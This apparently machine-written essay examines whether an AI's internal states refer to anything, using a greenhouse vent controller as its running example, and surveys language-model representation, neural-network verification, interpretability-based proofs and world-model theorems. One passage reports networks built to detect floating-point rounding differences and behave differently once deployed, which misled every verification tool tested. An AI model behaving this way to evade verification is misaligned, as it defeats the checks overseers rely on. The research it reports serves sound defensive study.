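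True beliefs also don't guarantee success, because the vent motor can jam. Defenders have revised the theory to deal with such cases, but González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the revisions don't solve the theory's problems.

*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* points out a further problem. Success semantics and some related theories explain a belief's truth by the success of actions, so they can't also use its truth to explain that success. This matters here because a referent for P was supposed to help explain the 940 good days. A theory based on history can avoid part of this problem. If successes in training fixed what P stands for, the truth of P on a later day can still help to explain why the controller chose well that day, but P's truth can't explain the successes in training.

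### What the training signal depended on

So far we have assumed that training rewarded the controller for dealing with humid air. Suppose instead that the controller learned to match a label, "open" or "shut", in each day's record. The labels could come from a grower who judged the air and the plants, from an old automatic vent that followed the sensor, or from an assistant who opened the vent the day after watering. The table shows the label each would have given on the two kinds of day missing from the records, assuming that Q is false.

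| Source of the labels | Fog, no watering | Sensor stuck high in dry air | Referent of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grower judging the air | Open | Shut | Humid air |
| Automatic vent | Open | Open | High reading |
| Assistant's routine | Shut | Shut | Watering |

Since neither kind of day occurred, all three sources would have produced the same labels. Three controllers trained on those labels from the same starting point would be identical. But if success in training meant matching the labels, P would refer to something different in each controller.

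Fodor used a version of this point as an objection, arguing that if flies and small dark moving things always coincide where frogs live, we can equally well say that the frog's detector is for either one. The best reply is that two things can coincide while only one of them causes the result. A fly nourishes a frog because it is food, not because it is dark. Likewise, the grower's labels would have changed if the air alone had been different, though that never happened.

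On this view, the grower may discover what P refers to by asking how the records were made, without opening the controller. If the records came from a stranger who kept no notes, people may never find out what P refers to, but the referent would still be a fact about the controller's history. Tests that vary the air and the sensor separately would show what P follows now, but all three controllers would give the same results.

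### Being wrong when the choice succeeds

If P has a referent, whether P is correct is separate from whether the controller's choices succeed. Suppose the grower's judgement supplied the labels, so P is about the air. In the second year the sensor reads high on 150 days, but on 30 of them it is stuck and the air is dry. The vent opens on all 150 days, and on 20 of the 30 dry days this is the right choice anyway because the greenhouse has overheated. The grower's notebook therefore records only ten bad choices from these faults, although P was wrong on all 30 days.

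The choice can also be bad when P is correct. If the air is humid and P is true, but Q has failed to register a frost, the vent opens and the plants suffer.

The referent also determines how well the evidence supported P. That year the air was humid on 120 of the 150 days with a high reading, so a high reading gave "the air is humid" 80 per cent support. This holds even if the grower doesn't know what P is about, so the controller could be responding well or badly to evidence without anyone being able to tell which.

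This is the view's main contribution to the question of rationality, but it is limited. A state can be mistaken through bad luck, as the man crossing the street was about his safety. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the norms in these theories are descriptive. They let us say that a state has malfunctioned, as we might say of a slow watch, but that alone doesn't tell us what the system ought to do.

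In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that, for the kind of representation Wu has in mind, the system's own organisation must register a mistake as a failure. An outside observer's verdict isn't enough. Once training has ended, nothing in the controller registers that P was wrong. Wu also objects that theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents only by assuming a system already organised to use representations. A defender could reply that the sensor, the rule and the motor are organised by cause and effect, which we can describe without mentioning content, but this answers the second objection better than it answers the requirement that the system register its own mistakes.

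### What language models represent

Philosophers now argue about the training signals of large language models. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They then usually fine-tune the model, often by having people compare its answers and training it to give the kind they prefer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training and use can give a model's states referents outside language if two conditions are met. A state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected the state because it carries that information. They think that models easily meet the first condition, because people who live in the world wrote the training text. Most people can likewise think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

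For the second condition, they imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by factual accuracy. Training then favours states that help the model give accurate answers, and an answer's accuracy depends on the facts. The model may still make things up, because a state can have the function of tracking a fact and fail at it. They argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned from lists of moves to predict moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity tracks the board, and its predictions change when researchers alter that activity.

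In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod doubts that pre-trained models have such functions and finds it odd that a marginal procedure like fine-tuning could determine whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that they are not trying to explain why the models are impressive. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive output without such states. Another doubt is whether training resembles natural selection closely enough. Goldstein and Levinstein think it does, although they concede in the 2024 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that mutations are random while training adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces error. That difference doesn't seem to matter here, since in both cases a state persists because of what it did.

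Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the other kind of relation, structural correspondence. Abdou and colleagues had found that several models' internal patterns for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams argues that this match isn't enough for representation, because the statistics of colour words may be arranged the same way, and the model may be using those instead. He also requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and that its success depend on how closely those relations match the thing represented. The shades of a person's neurons would fail the first requirement even if they mirrored something outside, since nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. If distances in a frog's neural activity happened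 to match distances between asteroids, they would fail the second.

Williams thinks that what counts as success for a model depends on its training. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write. He thinks that pre-training gives a model the prediction task, and that fine-tuning on human ratings can give it something like the naming task. But a pre-trained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. He suggests settling this by separately strengthening the match with the real world and the match with word statistics, to see which improves performance more.

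Others are more sceptical. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any implicit beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens, because training teaches it only to predict tokens. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) applies the selection requirement and concludes that pre-trained models represent which words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning redirects their states towards human beliefs. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) similarly argues that the models borrow their connection to the world from human raters.

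The argument from token prediction is hasty because it equates what a state represents with the task that training scores directly. Othello-GPT shows how a network can come to track something else in order to do that task. The ICML paper's point about beliefs is stronger. If no judge has heard about Kraków, the judges will keep rewarding "Warsaw". The training signal then depends on the facts only through what the judges believe.

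A state trained on judges' ratings could be about the facts or about what the judges believe. The two are hard to separate because careful judges check their answers, so their beliefs depend on the facts much as the reading depends on the air. By Neander's rule, the state is about the facts if training favoured agreement with the judges as a means to accuracy. If the developers threw out ratings they found to be false, that would be evidence that it did. If they only wanted answers that people like, the sceptics' interpretation is better. The answer may therefore differ between models, and between states of the same model. It also affects what counts as an error. After the move, a state that leads to "Warsaw" is wrong if it is about Poland but right if it is about what people believe. According to the ICML paper, a system can understand things without its states being directed at the world,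 so even the sceptics' answer need not count against a model's competence.

In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model's states may track features of the world for which people have no concept, because its training is so unlike a human upbringing. P could be such a state, in which case all three of the grower's candidates are wrong.

### Swampman

If history determines what a state is about, then the states of a thing without a history aren't about anything. Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, talks and acts as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. On theories such as Millikan's, nothing in Swampman's head is about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

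Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a similar case for language models, in which an untrained model happens by chance to start with exactly the same weights as a fully trained one. They accept that its states would represent nothing, since no history determines which of its outputs are successes.

The greenhouse version is awkward for anyone who thinks that rationality requires responding to evidence. A controller with the same wiring and rule that came about by chance would make the same choices as the trained one. But its P would stand for nothing, so the controller could not respond well or badly to evidence about the air. One controller could then be rational and the other not, even though no one could tell them apart by any future test.

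Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is wrong. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible. Papineau replies that his theory is about what content is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Critics doubt that this fits with his claim to explain what content consists in.

The objection also weakens over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the accidental model's states functions. Use might do the same for the accidental controller. If the grower tries it for a season and keeps it because it chose well, its success helps explain why it is still there, and Shea counts this as one of the processes that give rise to functions.

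### Functions without history

Most supporters of these theories base functions on history, as *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* notes. A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, proposes looking instead at what people design, deploy or use AI systems to do. An internal part's function is then whatever it does to contribute to that purpose.

A part can have a function even if the people involved know nothing about it. Ancient Roman concrete lasts in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans wanted concrete that would last and didn't know about the plates, but the paper argues that resisting fractures was still the minerals' function. In the same way, if the grower uses the controller to prevent mould, and P contributes by carrying information about humidity, then P stands for humid air. This holds even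 if the training labels came from the old automatic vent or the controller came about by chance. The paper argues that this view suits researchers who look inside AI systems, because they usually want to know how a system will fail at its present job.

The proposal can't explain where content comes from, since it relies on people's intentions, which already have content. That is a serious fault in a theory of the mind but a smaller one here, because the grower only needs a standard by which P can be wrong.

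This view has a stranger consequence for rationality. Suppose a second grower installs an identical controller to check whether the assistant watered the plants, and treats an open vent as a sign that they did. In the second controller, P stands for watering. On a foggy day without watering, P is true in both greenhouses but correct only in the first, even though the two controllers are in the same state and have the same evidence.

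## Can good decisions be proved without knowing what the states refer to?

Two identical controllers always move the vent in the same way, even if P refers to something different in each, so a proof about the vent would hold for both. Will Sawin had this kind of proof in mind in the 2011 exchange. He took "the AI could be thinking rationally" to mean that its true-false objects might be parts of a program that "provably calculates rational decisions every time". The deleted commenter replied that any such proof must already supply the referents, because knowing that a program always decides rationally is the same as knowing how it does so.

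### Checking all four cases

Suppose a simpler controller has two on/off inputs. One is on when the humidity sensor reads above 80 per cent, and the other when an outdoor thermometer reads below freezing. Training has connected these inputs to P and Q in some way, and the vent opens when P is true and Q is false. The grower specifies that the vent should open if the humidity input is on and the frost input is off, and otherwise stay shut. There are only four cases to check, one for each combination of inputs.

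| Humidity input | Frost input | P | Q | Vent | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | False | False | Shut | Shut |
| Off | On | True | True | Shut | Shut |
| On | Off | True | False | Open | Open |
| On | On | False | True | Shut | Shut |

The last two columns agree in every row, which completes the proof. The grower could have covered the columns for P and Q and still checked this. In this controller, P is true when exactly one input is on. But the proof doesn't establish what P refers to, because the vent's behavior and the proof would both have been the same if P had copied the humidity input instead.

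The grower does need to know one fact about the inside of the controller, which is that the vent depends only on the present inputs. Otherwise, a sealed controller could pass four trials and fail the fifth because a hidden counter had reached five. If the controller had one bit of memory, the grower would have to check eight cases, four for each value of the bit. The grower would need to know that the bit exists, but not what it records.

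The grower does, however, have to know what the words of the specification refer to. If someone had swapped the two input wires, the table would prove something useless. Even with the right wires, the table covers only the readings, not the air. If the sensor sticks at a high reading when the air is dry and there is no frost, the vent opens, as the specification requires.

To show that the decisions are rational, the grower must also show that the specification requires the right ones. With the earlier values of 10 for a needed opening and −5 for a needless one, opening is the better choice whenever the chance of needing ventilation is above one in three. If records show that this chance is 80 per cent when only the humidity input is on, and 10 per cent in each of the other three cases, then the specification requires the better choice in every row.

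Suppose the sensor ages and sticks so often that the 80 per cent falls to 30. Opening is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the controller is making a bad bet even though it still meets its specification every time. The proof that its decisions are rational depended on the accuracy of the grower's figures for the greenhouse, which came from a track record.

### Perfect play from a table

In chess the rules settle what each move leads to, so nobody has to estimate anything about the environment. An endgame table covers every position with a small number of pieces and records whether the player to move can force a win. A program builds it by working backwards from checkmate:

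1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if there is at least one legal move and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then mark the remaining positions as drawn.

Since 2018, players have been able to look up any chess position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, if neither side can still castle. A program that also stores the number of moves to mate can play these endings perfectly without anything that represents an attack or a safe king.

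We can use the table to check a network trained to play king and rook against king. This would answer the commenter if they objected that a table has no mysterious states between the position and the move. There are at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways to put three pieces on different squares, so a computer can test the network's move in every winning position. Each move must bring mate closer, whatever the opponent replies, because a network that only kept the win available might shuffle its rook back and forth forever. If every move passes this test, the network wins from every winning position, and we can prove this without knowing what its internal states stand for.

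The result still depends on which rules the table uses. Some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence. In a tournament, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A table built without this rule will record some tournament draws as wins.

Perfect play also doesn't show that the player is thinking. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up stored replies for every possible exchange up to some length. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however sensible it sounded. An endgame table marks positions as won or not won and provably leads to the best move, so it seems to meet Sawin's definition of thinking rationally. That definition describes good decisions better than it describes thinking.

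### Proofs about trained networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, so its mistakes could be fatal. According to *Reluplex* (2017), its development had focused on a large lookup table from sensor measurements to advice. Engineers then replaced the table with 45 small networks trained to do the same job. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs (such as the distance to the other aircraft), and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a trained network had unsafe regions that were absent from the original table.

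Researchers therefore check the networks against written properties. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The property covers a continuous range of distances, angles and speeds, so nobody can test every case separately. It refers to aircraft and advice but to none of the 300 neurons.

Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if that is positive, in which case the neuron is active, and otherwise outputs 0. For any given pattern of active neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one by one. The best tools use branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. They calculate limits on the output, and if those are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem by dividing up the inputs or by fixing whether a neuron is active.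 They continue until they have proved every part or found a counterexample.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so bounding them separately only proves that the sum is at most 2. But if we split the inputs at zero, one neuron outputs 0 in each half and the other outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. The proof doesn't depend on what either neuron stands for.

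These tools have improved since the ACAS Xu properties were first checked, when runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each property. The most successful tool settled 2,575 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. Size is still a serious limit for some kinds of proof. *FocusBranch* (2026) gives exact answers about what happens when a few of a network's inputs change, but the largest networks it was tested on had thousands of neurons.

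In one set of problems in the competition, it is unclear what the inputs refer to. A small network has to recognise when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They collect several rewordings of a question, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting points, and use the tools to try to prove that the network gives the right answer throughout the box. But some points in the box may not match any sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it. A proof would cover every point in the box, but how much it showed about questions would depend on what the points stand for.

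The physical machine can also differ from the network in the proof. Computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁷ and then subtracting 10¹⁷ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verification tool the researchers tested. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The commenter was right that a proof about a program needs a physical connection, but here the connection is between the mathematical network and the machine that runs it, and it doesn't involve what the internal states represent.

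### When understanding shortens the proof

An example from ordinary programming supports the commenter's view better. Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers by keeping a running total. Lists can be any length, so nobody can check them all. A programmer instead proves that after each step the total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. If that holds after one step, it holds after the next, so it holds at the end of the list. This proof does involve interpreting an internal state, the running total.

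However, the proof uses only a mathematical relation between the total and the inputs, so it works whether the total stands for euros or kilograms. Likewise, a proof might use the fact that P is true exactly when one input is on, without anyone deciding whether P is about the readings, the weather or nothing.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this sort of understanding helps. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can run a network on all of them and count the correct answers.

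They then studied how the networks work. Each network gives every number in the list a weight, which roughly triples when the number goes up by one, and then copies the number with the most weight. They used this and other findings to write shorter proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. One of these proofs relies on the network's simple structure. To show that a network gets 5, 20, 40, 12 right, the proof only has to check simpler lists with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the list, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. Many lists share the same simpler ones, so the proof needs far fewer checks.

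| Method | Approximate operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The first row is evidence against the commenter's view, since running the network on every list gives the best guarantee that it picks the largest number, without requiring any knowledge of how it does so. But this works only for short lists. Moving to lists of 20 numbers would multiply the work in the first row by about 4 × 10²⁹, and the work in the second by only about 25. For anything much larger than these networks, a proof needs some knowledge of how the system works.

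The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanations leave something out. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of plus or minus 0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 1. Gross and colleagues found that such allowances can build up until the guarantee is worthless, even when the actual errors are small.

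However, the guarantee holds even if the explanation is mistaken. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case limit on the network's performance. Gross and colleagues prove separately that their calculations never overstate any network's accuracy. A poor explanation therefore leads to a low figure or a long calculation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations of networks trained on another mathematical task, and its own explanation gave better guarantees with shorter proofs.

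Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to generate them from a crosscoder, which describes activity at many layers of a network using a single set of features. So far this gives useful limits within a single layer but not for a whole model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the narrower aim of checking whether a small circuit taken from a transformer makes the same decisions as a readable program on a stated set of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), compact proofs and a related method for finding circuits with guarantees still work only on small models.

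For large models, the labels that people give to internal states may be too unstable to use in a proof. Researchers often study a language model through a simpler stand-in network, whose features have readable labels. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which the main features for a sentence describe growing a pathogen, but describe workplace culture after a slight rewording. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far stand-ins can differ from individual layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Retraining a stand-in made the limit about 90 per cent tighter, but they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that each would stay in the top 20 under rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording. Their tools can't yet handle the whole model at once.

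### What each side keeps

Sawin can still claim that a proof may cover a program whose true-false states nobody has interpreted, even if those states refer to nothing. Such a proof also removes the commenter's worry that the AI was "incredibly lucky", because if the controller passes in all four rows, it will meet its specification tomorrow without luck, as long as the hardware works.

The commenter is still right that nobody can prove a decision rational without connecting the program to the world. The grower has to know what the inputs measure, what the output does and what the goal is, and have a sound model of how these are related. The commenter is also largely right about big systems, where no one can check every case, so a proof needs some account of the mechanism.

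Every state in a circuit depends on the inputs in some way. So if the commenter tried to keep more of their position by counting "exactly one input is on" as P's referent, because anyone with the wiring diagram can work it out, every state would have a referent by the same standard.

Both sides need goals that a proof doesn't supply. A proof can show that the controller makes the best choices given the values 10 and −5, but the grower has to choose those values first.

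## Does lasting success require internal states that match the world?

A grower can prove that a controller meets its specification without knowing what P stands for. But perhaps no system could keep succeeding at many different tasks unless something inside it matched the world. If so, a broad enough record of success would be evidence of a match, and we could learn more from a track record than it has seemed so far. Several theorems bear on this, as do experiments on networks trained to predict orbits and board games.

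### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem establishes much less than its title suggests. On its reading, the theorem shows under strong assumptions that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, with one action for each state, and this rule counts as the model. But the rule could assign the same action to every state. If a greenhouse is most predictable when its vent stays shut, a vent that has rusted shut regulates the greenhouse perfectly and would therefore count as a model of it.

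### Reading probabilities off choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove something closer to that title. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action in each state determines the probabilities of the next states, which stay fixed over time, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, and it chooses each action, without randomising, from the goal it is given and the history so far. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of all these transition probabilities. This requires more than being able to tell which state the environment is in.

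A goal is a sequence of steps, such as taking a certain action now, reaching a certain state next, or reaching it eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, and completing any one of them is enough. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

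Their Theorem 1 is that the behaviour of such an agent determines an estimate of each probability p, and that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5, the goal depth is 101 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.075. The estimate is therefore between about 0.425 and 0.575.

The proof works by giving the agent pairs of goals that it can't pursue together. Suppose a controller far more versatile than the one with P and Q accepts goals as instructions. We want to know the chance that opening the vent in humid air leaves the air dry an hour later.

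1. Set the controller a task with 50 attempts. In each one, it must wait for or bring about humid air, open the vent, and see whether the air is dry an hour later.
2. Offer it two ways to succeed. If its very first action is to open the vent, at most k of the 50 attempts must dry the air. If its first action is to shut the vent, more than k of them must.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise it until the first action changes from "shut" to "open".
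4. Divide that value of k by 50.

The first action only places a bet, and the questioner doesn't need to see the rest. Each attempt takes two steps, so the goal has a depth of 101, counting the first action.

If p is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 successes is about 0.44 and the chance of more than 24 is about 0.56, so at k = 24 the better bet is "shut". At k = 25 the two chances are reversed. A perfect controller switches at 25, which gives an estimate of 25/50, exactly the right value. A controller with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 25, because the worse bet's chance of winning is only about 80 per cent of the better bet's, and the controller has to reach 90 per cent. A controller with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, which would give an estimate between 0.46 and 0.54. The formula is looser than this because it has to cover every probability and every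 depth.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. The estimates improve as the failure rate falls or the goals get deeper. For any failure rate below 1, they become as accurate as we like if the goals are deep enough. Halving the error bound requires goals about four times as deep.

Rare events are an exception at any fixed depth. Suppose opening the vent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming it. The chance of no jam in 50 attempts is about 95 per cent, so the controller should bet on "no jams" whether the true probability is 0.001 or 0. An agent can do very well on goals of this depth without knowing that the vent ever jams. The theorem would therefore give little reassurance to a grower worried about fog in a greenhouse that rarely has any.

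An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs to know which action is most likely to work, but it need not know any of the probabilities. Theorem 2 shows that when an agent is perfect at goals settled by the very next state, its behaviour places no limit on any single probability. If opening and shutting the vent were equally likely to dry the air, for example, both choices would be equally good whether that probability was 0, 0.5 or 1, so the agent's choice would not reveal its value.

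The controller with P and Q is much closer to this kind of agent. It makes one choice a day, and the grower judges that choice the same evening. Theorem 1 would not apply to it even if its record grew from 1,000 days to 10,000, because the theorem requires a wide range of goals that take many steps.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents had between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. At a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model built from their experience.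 The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing world model without access to it, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a world model acquire one.

### Labels supplied in advance

To use the procedure, the questioner has to be able to ask for "humid air" in a form the agent accepts, and to recognise "dry air" and "opening the vent". The questioner therefore supplies the labels for states, goals and actions, and the procedure attaches a number to them, as in "opening the vent in humid air dries it with probability 0.5". This would not help a grower who wants to know what P stands for.

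The procedure also recovers the world model from the agent's behaviour alone. Richens and colleagues note that the agent's internal activity must contain the information, since that activity produces the behaviour. But the information need not be in any part that a researcher could identify. In principle, a table listing a good action for every goal and every possible history would meet the conditions of Theorem 1, and the questioner could recover the probabilities from it only by looking up many entries and comparing them. Richens and colleagues also say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

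Within these limits, the theorem avoids a problem with inferring beliefs from choices. Two controllers with different beliefs can act alike if their values also differ. Here the questioner sets the goals, and the theorem assumes that the agent achieves them in the real environment, so different values can't compensate for different beliefs. Savage's theorem, by contrast, can yield beliefs that have nothing to do with the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an interpreter may be able to assign a world model and a set of values even to an agent that acts purely at random.

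### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Real agents often randomise, and they rarely see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two bets every time, and we would learn nothing from its choices. The limit on the error is also looser, rising from about 0.075 to about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1.

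Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. The questioner can offer a choice between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. If the agent is indifferent between one success and two failures in a row, then p = (1 − p)², which makes p about 0.38.

The extension to partly hidden environments is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can act at random after its first action and still achieve them as well as any agent could, because it will eventually reach the required state. It uses its knowledge of the environment only to choose that first action, and it may achieve the goal without ever being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly.

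The result also depends on the goals referring to the real states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, an agent could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. In the greenhouse, dry air is a goal about the real state, while a low sensor reading is a goal about an observation. A controller that reliably achieves many goals about the air must contain information about the air. One that we have tested only on goals about the reading might contain information only about the sensor, and the two sets of tests would give the same results until the sensor failed. The problem of proxies therefore remains, because the theorems imply a match only with whatever the tests were about.

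### What an agent has to remember

In all these results, someone tells the agent its goal and the environment never changes. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that works in several environments without knowing which one it is in. Suppose a controller may be in either of two greenhouses. Opening the vent dries the air in one but lets in damp air from a pond in the other. At noon the sensor shows the same reading in both, but the controller should open the vent in only one of them.

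If the controller had the same memory in both greenhouses at that moment, it would act the same way in both and be wrong in one. To succeed in both, it must have kept some trace of earlier events, such as whether the air dried the last time it opened the vent. Yamin and colleagues prove that the memories must differ, and by how much. Suppose the controller always reaches this moment, a wrong choice lowers its result by 10 points, and its average result in each greenhouse is at most 1 point below the best possible. If we ignore the theorem's discount for later losses, the controller can choose wrongly at most one time in ten. It then opens the vent at least 90 per cent of the time in the dry greenhouse and at most 10 per cent of the time by the pond. The patterns of memory in the two greenhouses can therefore overlap by no more than 20 per cent.

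This comes closer than Theorem 1 to a statement about something like P. To succeed, the controller must have an internal state that differs between the two greenhouses, and a single bit that is true in one and false in the other would be enough. But the theorem doesn't specify what that bit would stand for. It could record the presence of a pond, a rise in humidity yesterday, or any other trace of the past that differs between them. The controller also doesn't have to remember differences that don't affect its choices. If two greenhouses had different dimensions but always required the same action, it could treat them as one.

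Yamin and colleagues also give a condition under which a decoder could recover the local probabilities from the memory itself. The memory must contain enough information to estimate the value of each action for a rich set of additional goals, chosen to test what happens one step later. This is a further assumption, because success at the original tasks doesn't guarantee that the memory contains that information.

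### Behaviour that fits the wrong model

No real agent is good at everything, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this limits what a uniform guarantee can show. They prove that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some deep goal on which it fails at a higher rate. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent with 99 per cent of the best possible chance on one step has only about 37 per cent of the best possible chance on a goal that repeats the step 100 times.

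They therefore test one probability at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that probability alone. If an agent passes the test, their limit on the error can be tighter. In the case computed earlier, it is about 0.04 instead of 0.075. The method can show where an agent's implied model agrees with the world, but only if someone already knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it.

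In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door where their agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and then the door. When they sent it to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck going in circles.

Another of their theorems shows how to take a goal at which an agent does badly and construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Suppose a controller keeps opening the vent beside the pond, although this makes the air damper. An interpreter could make sense of this using a false model of the greenhouse in which opening the vent dries the air.

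The theorem guarantees that the constructed model differs from the real environment in at least one probability, though the guaranteed difference can be small. If the best possible chance of success is 0.8, the agent has less than half that chance, the goals have a depth of 10, and the failure rate under the false model is 0.1, then the difference is at least about 0.017. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues, whose agents succeed in the real environment, but the observer must check that success independently before inferring that the recovered model is true. Otherwise the observer repeats the interpretationist's circle, first assuming that the agent is competent and then finding a world in which it is.

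### Tracking what is useful

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues have argued from evolutionary game theory that "fitness beats truth", meaning that natural selection favours perceptions tuned to survival over accurate ones. Suppose an animal does best with a middling amount of salt, and its senses can give only two signals. A sense that separates middling amounts from all others will serve it better than one that separates high amounts from low, even though only the second distinguishes more salt from less. Hoffman compares perceptions to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful because they hide the computer's workings. Critics reply that being middling is also a fact about the amount of salt, so the useful sense still corresponds to something in the world. They also point out that needs change. An animal that has just eaten a lot of salt needs less of it, and a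 sense tuned to its old needs will mislead it. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues published simulations in which accurate perception did better once the same senses had to serve many changing goals. This agrees with the contrast between Theorems 1 and 2, where varied, long-range goals require much more knowledge of the environment than immediate ones.

### Predicting orbits

The agents in these theorems act on their environment, but many learned systems only predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether very good prediction brings an understanding of the underlying mechanism. They used the history of astronomy as an analogy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by the force of gravity, which also let him solve many other problems.

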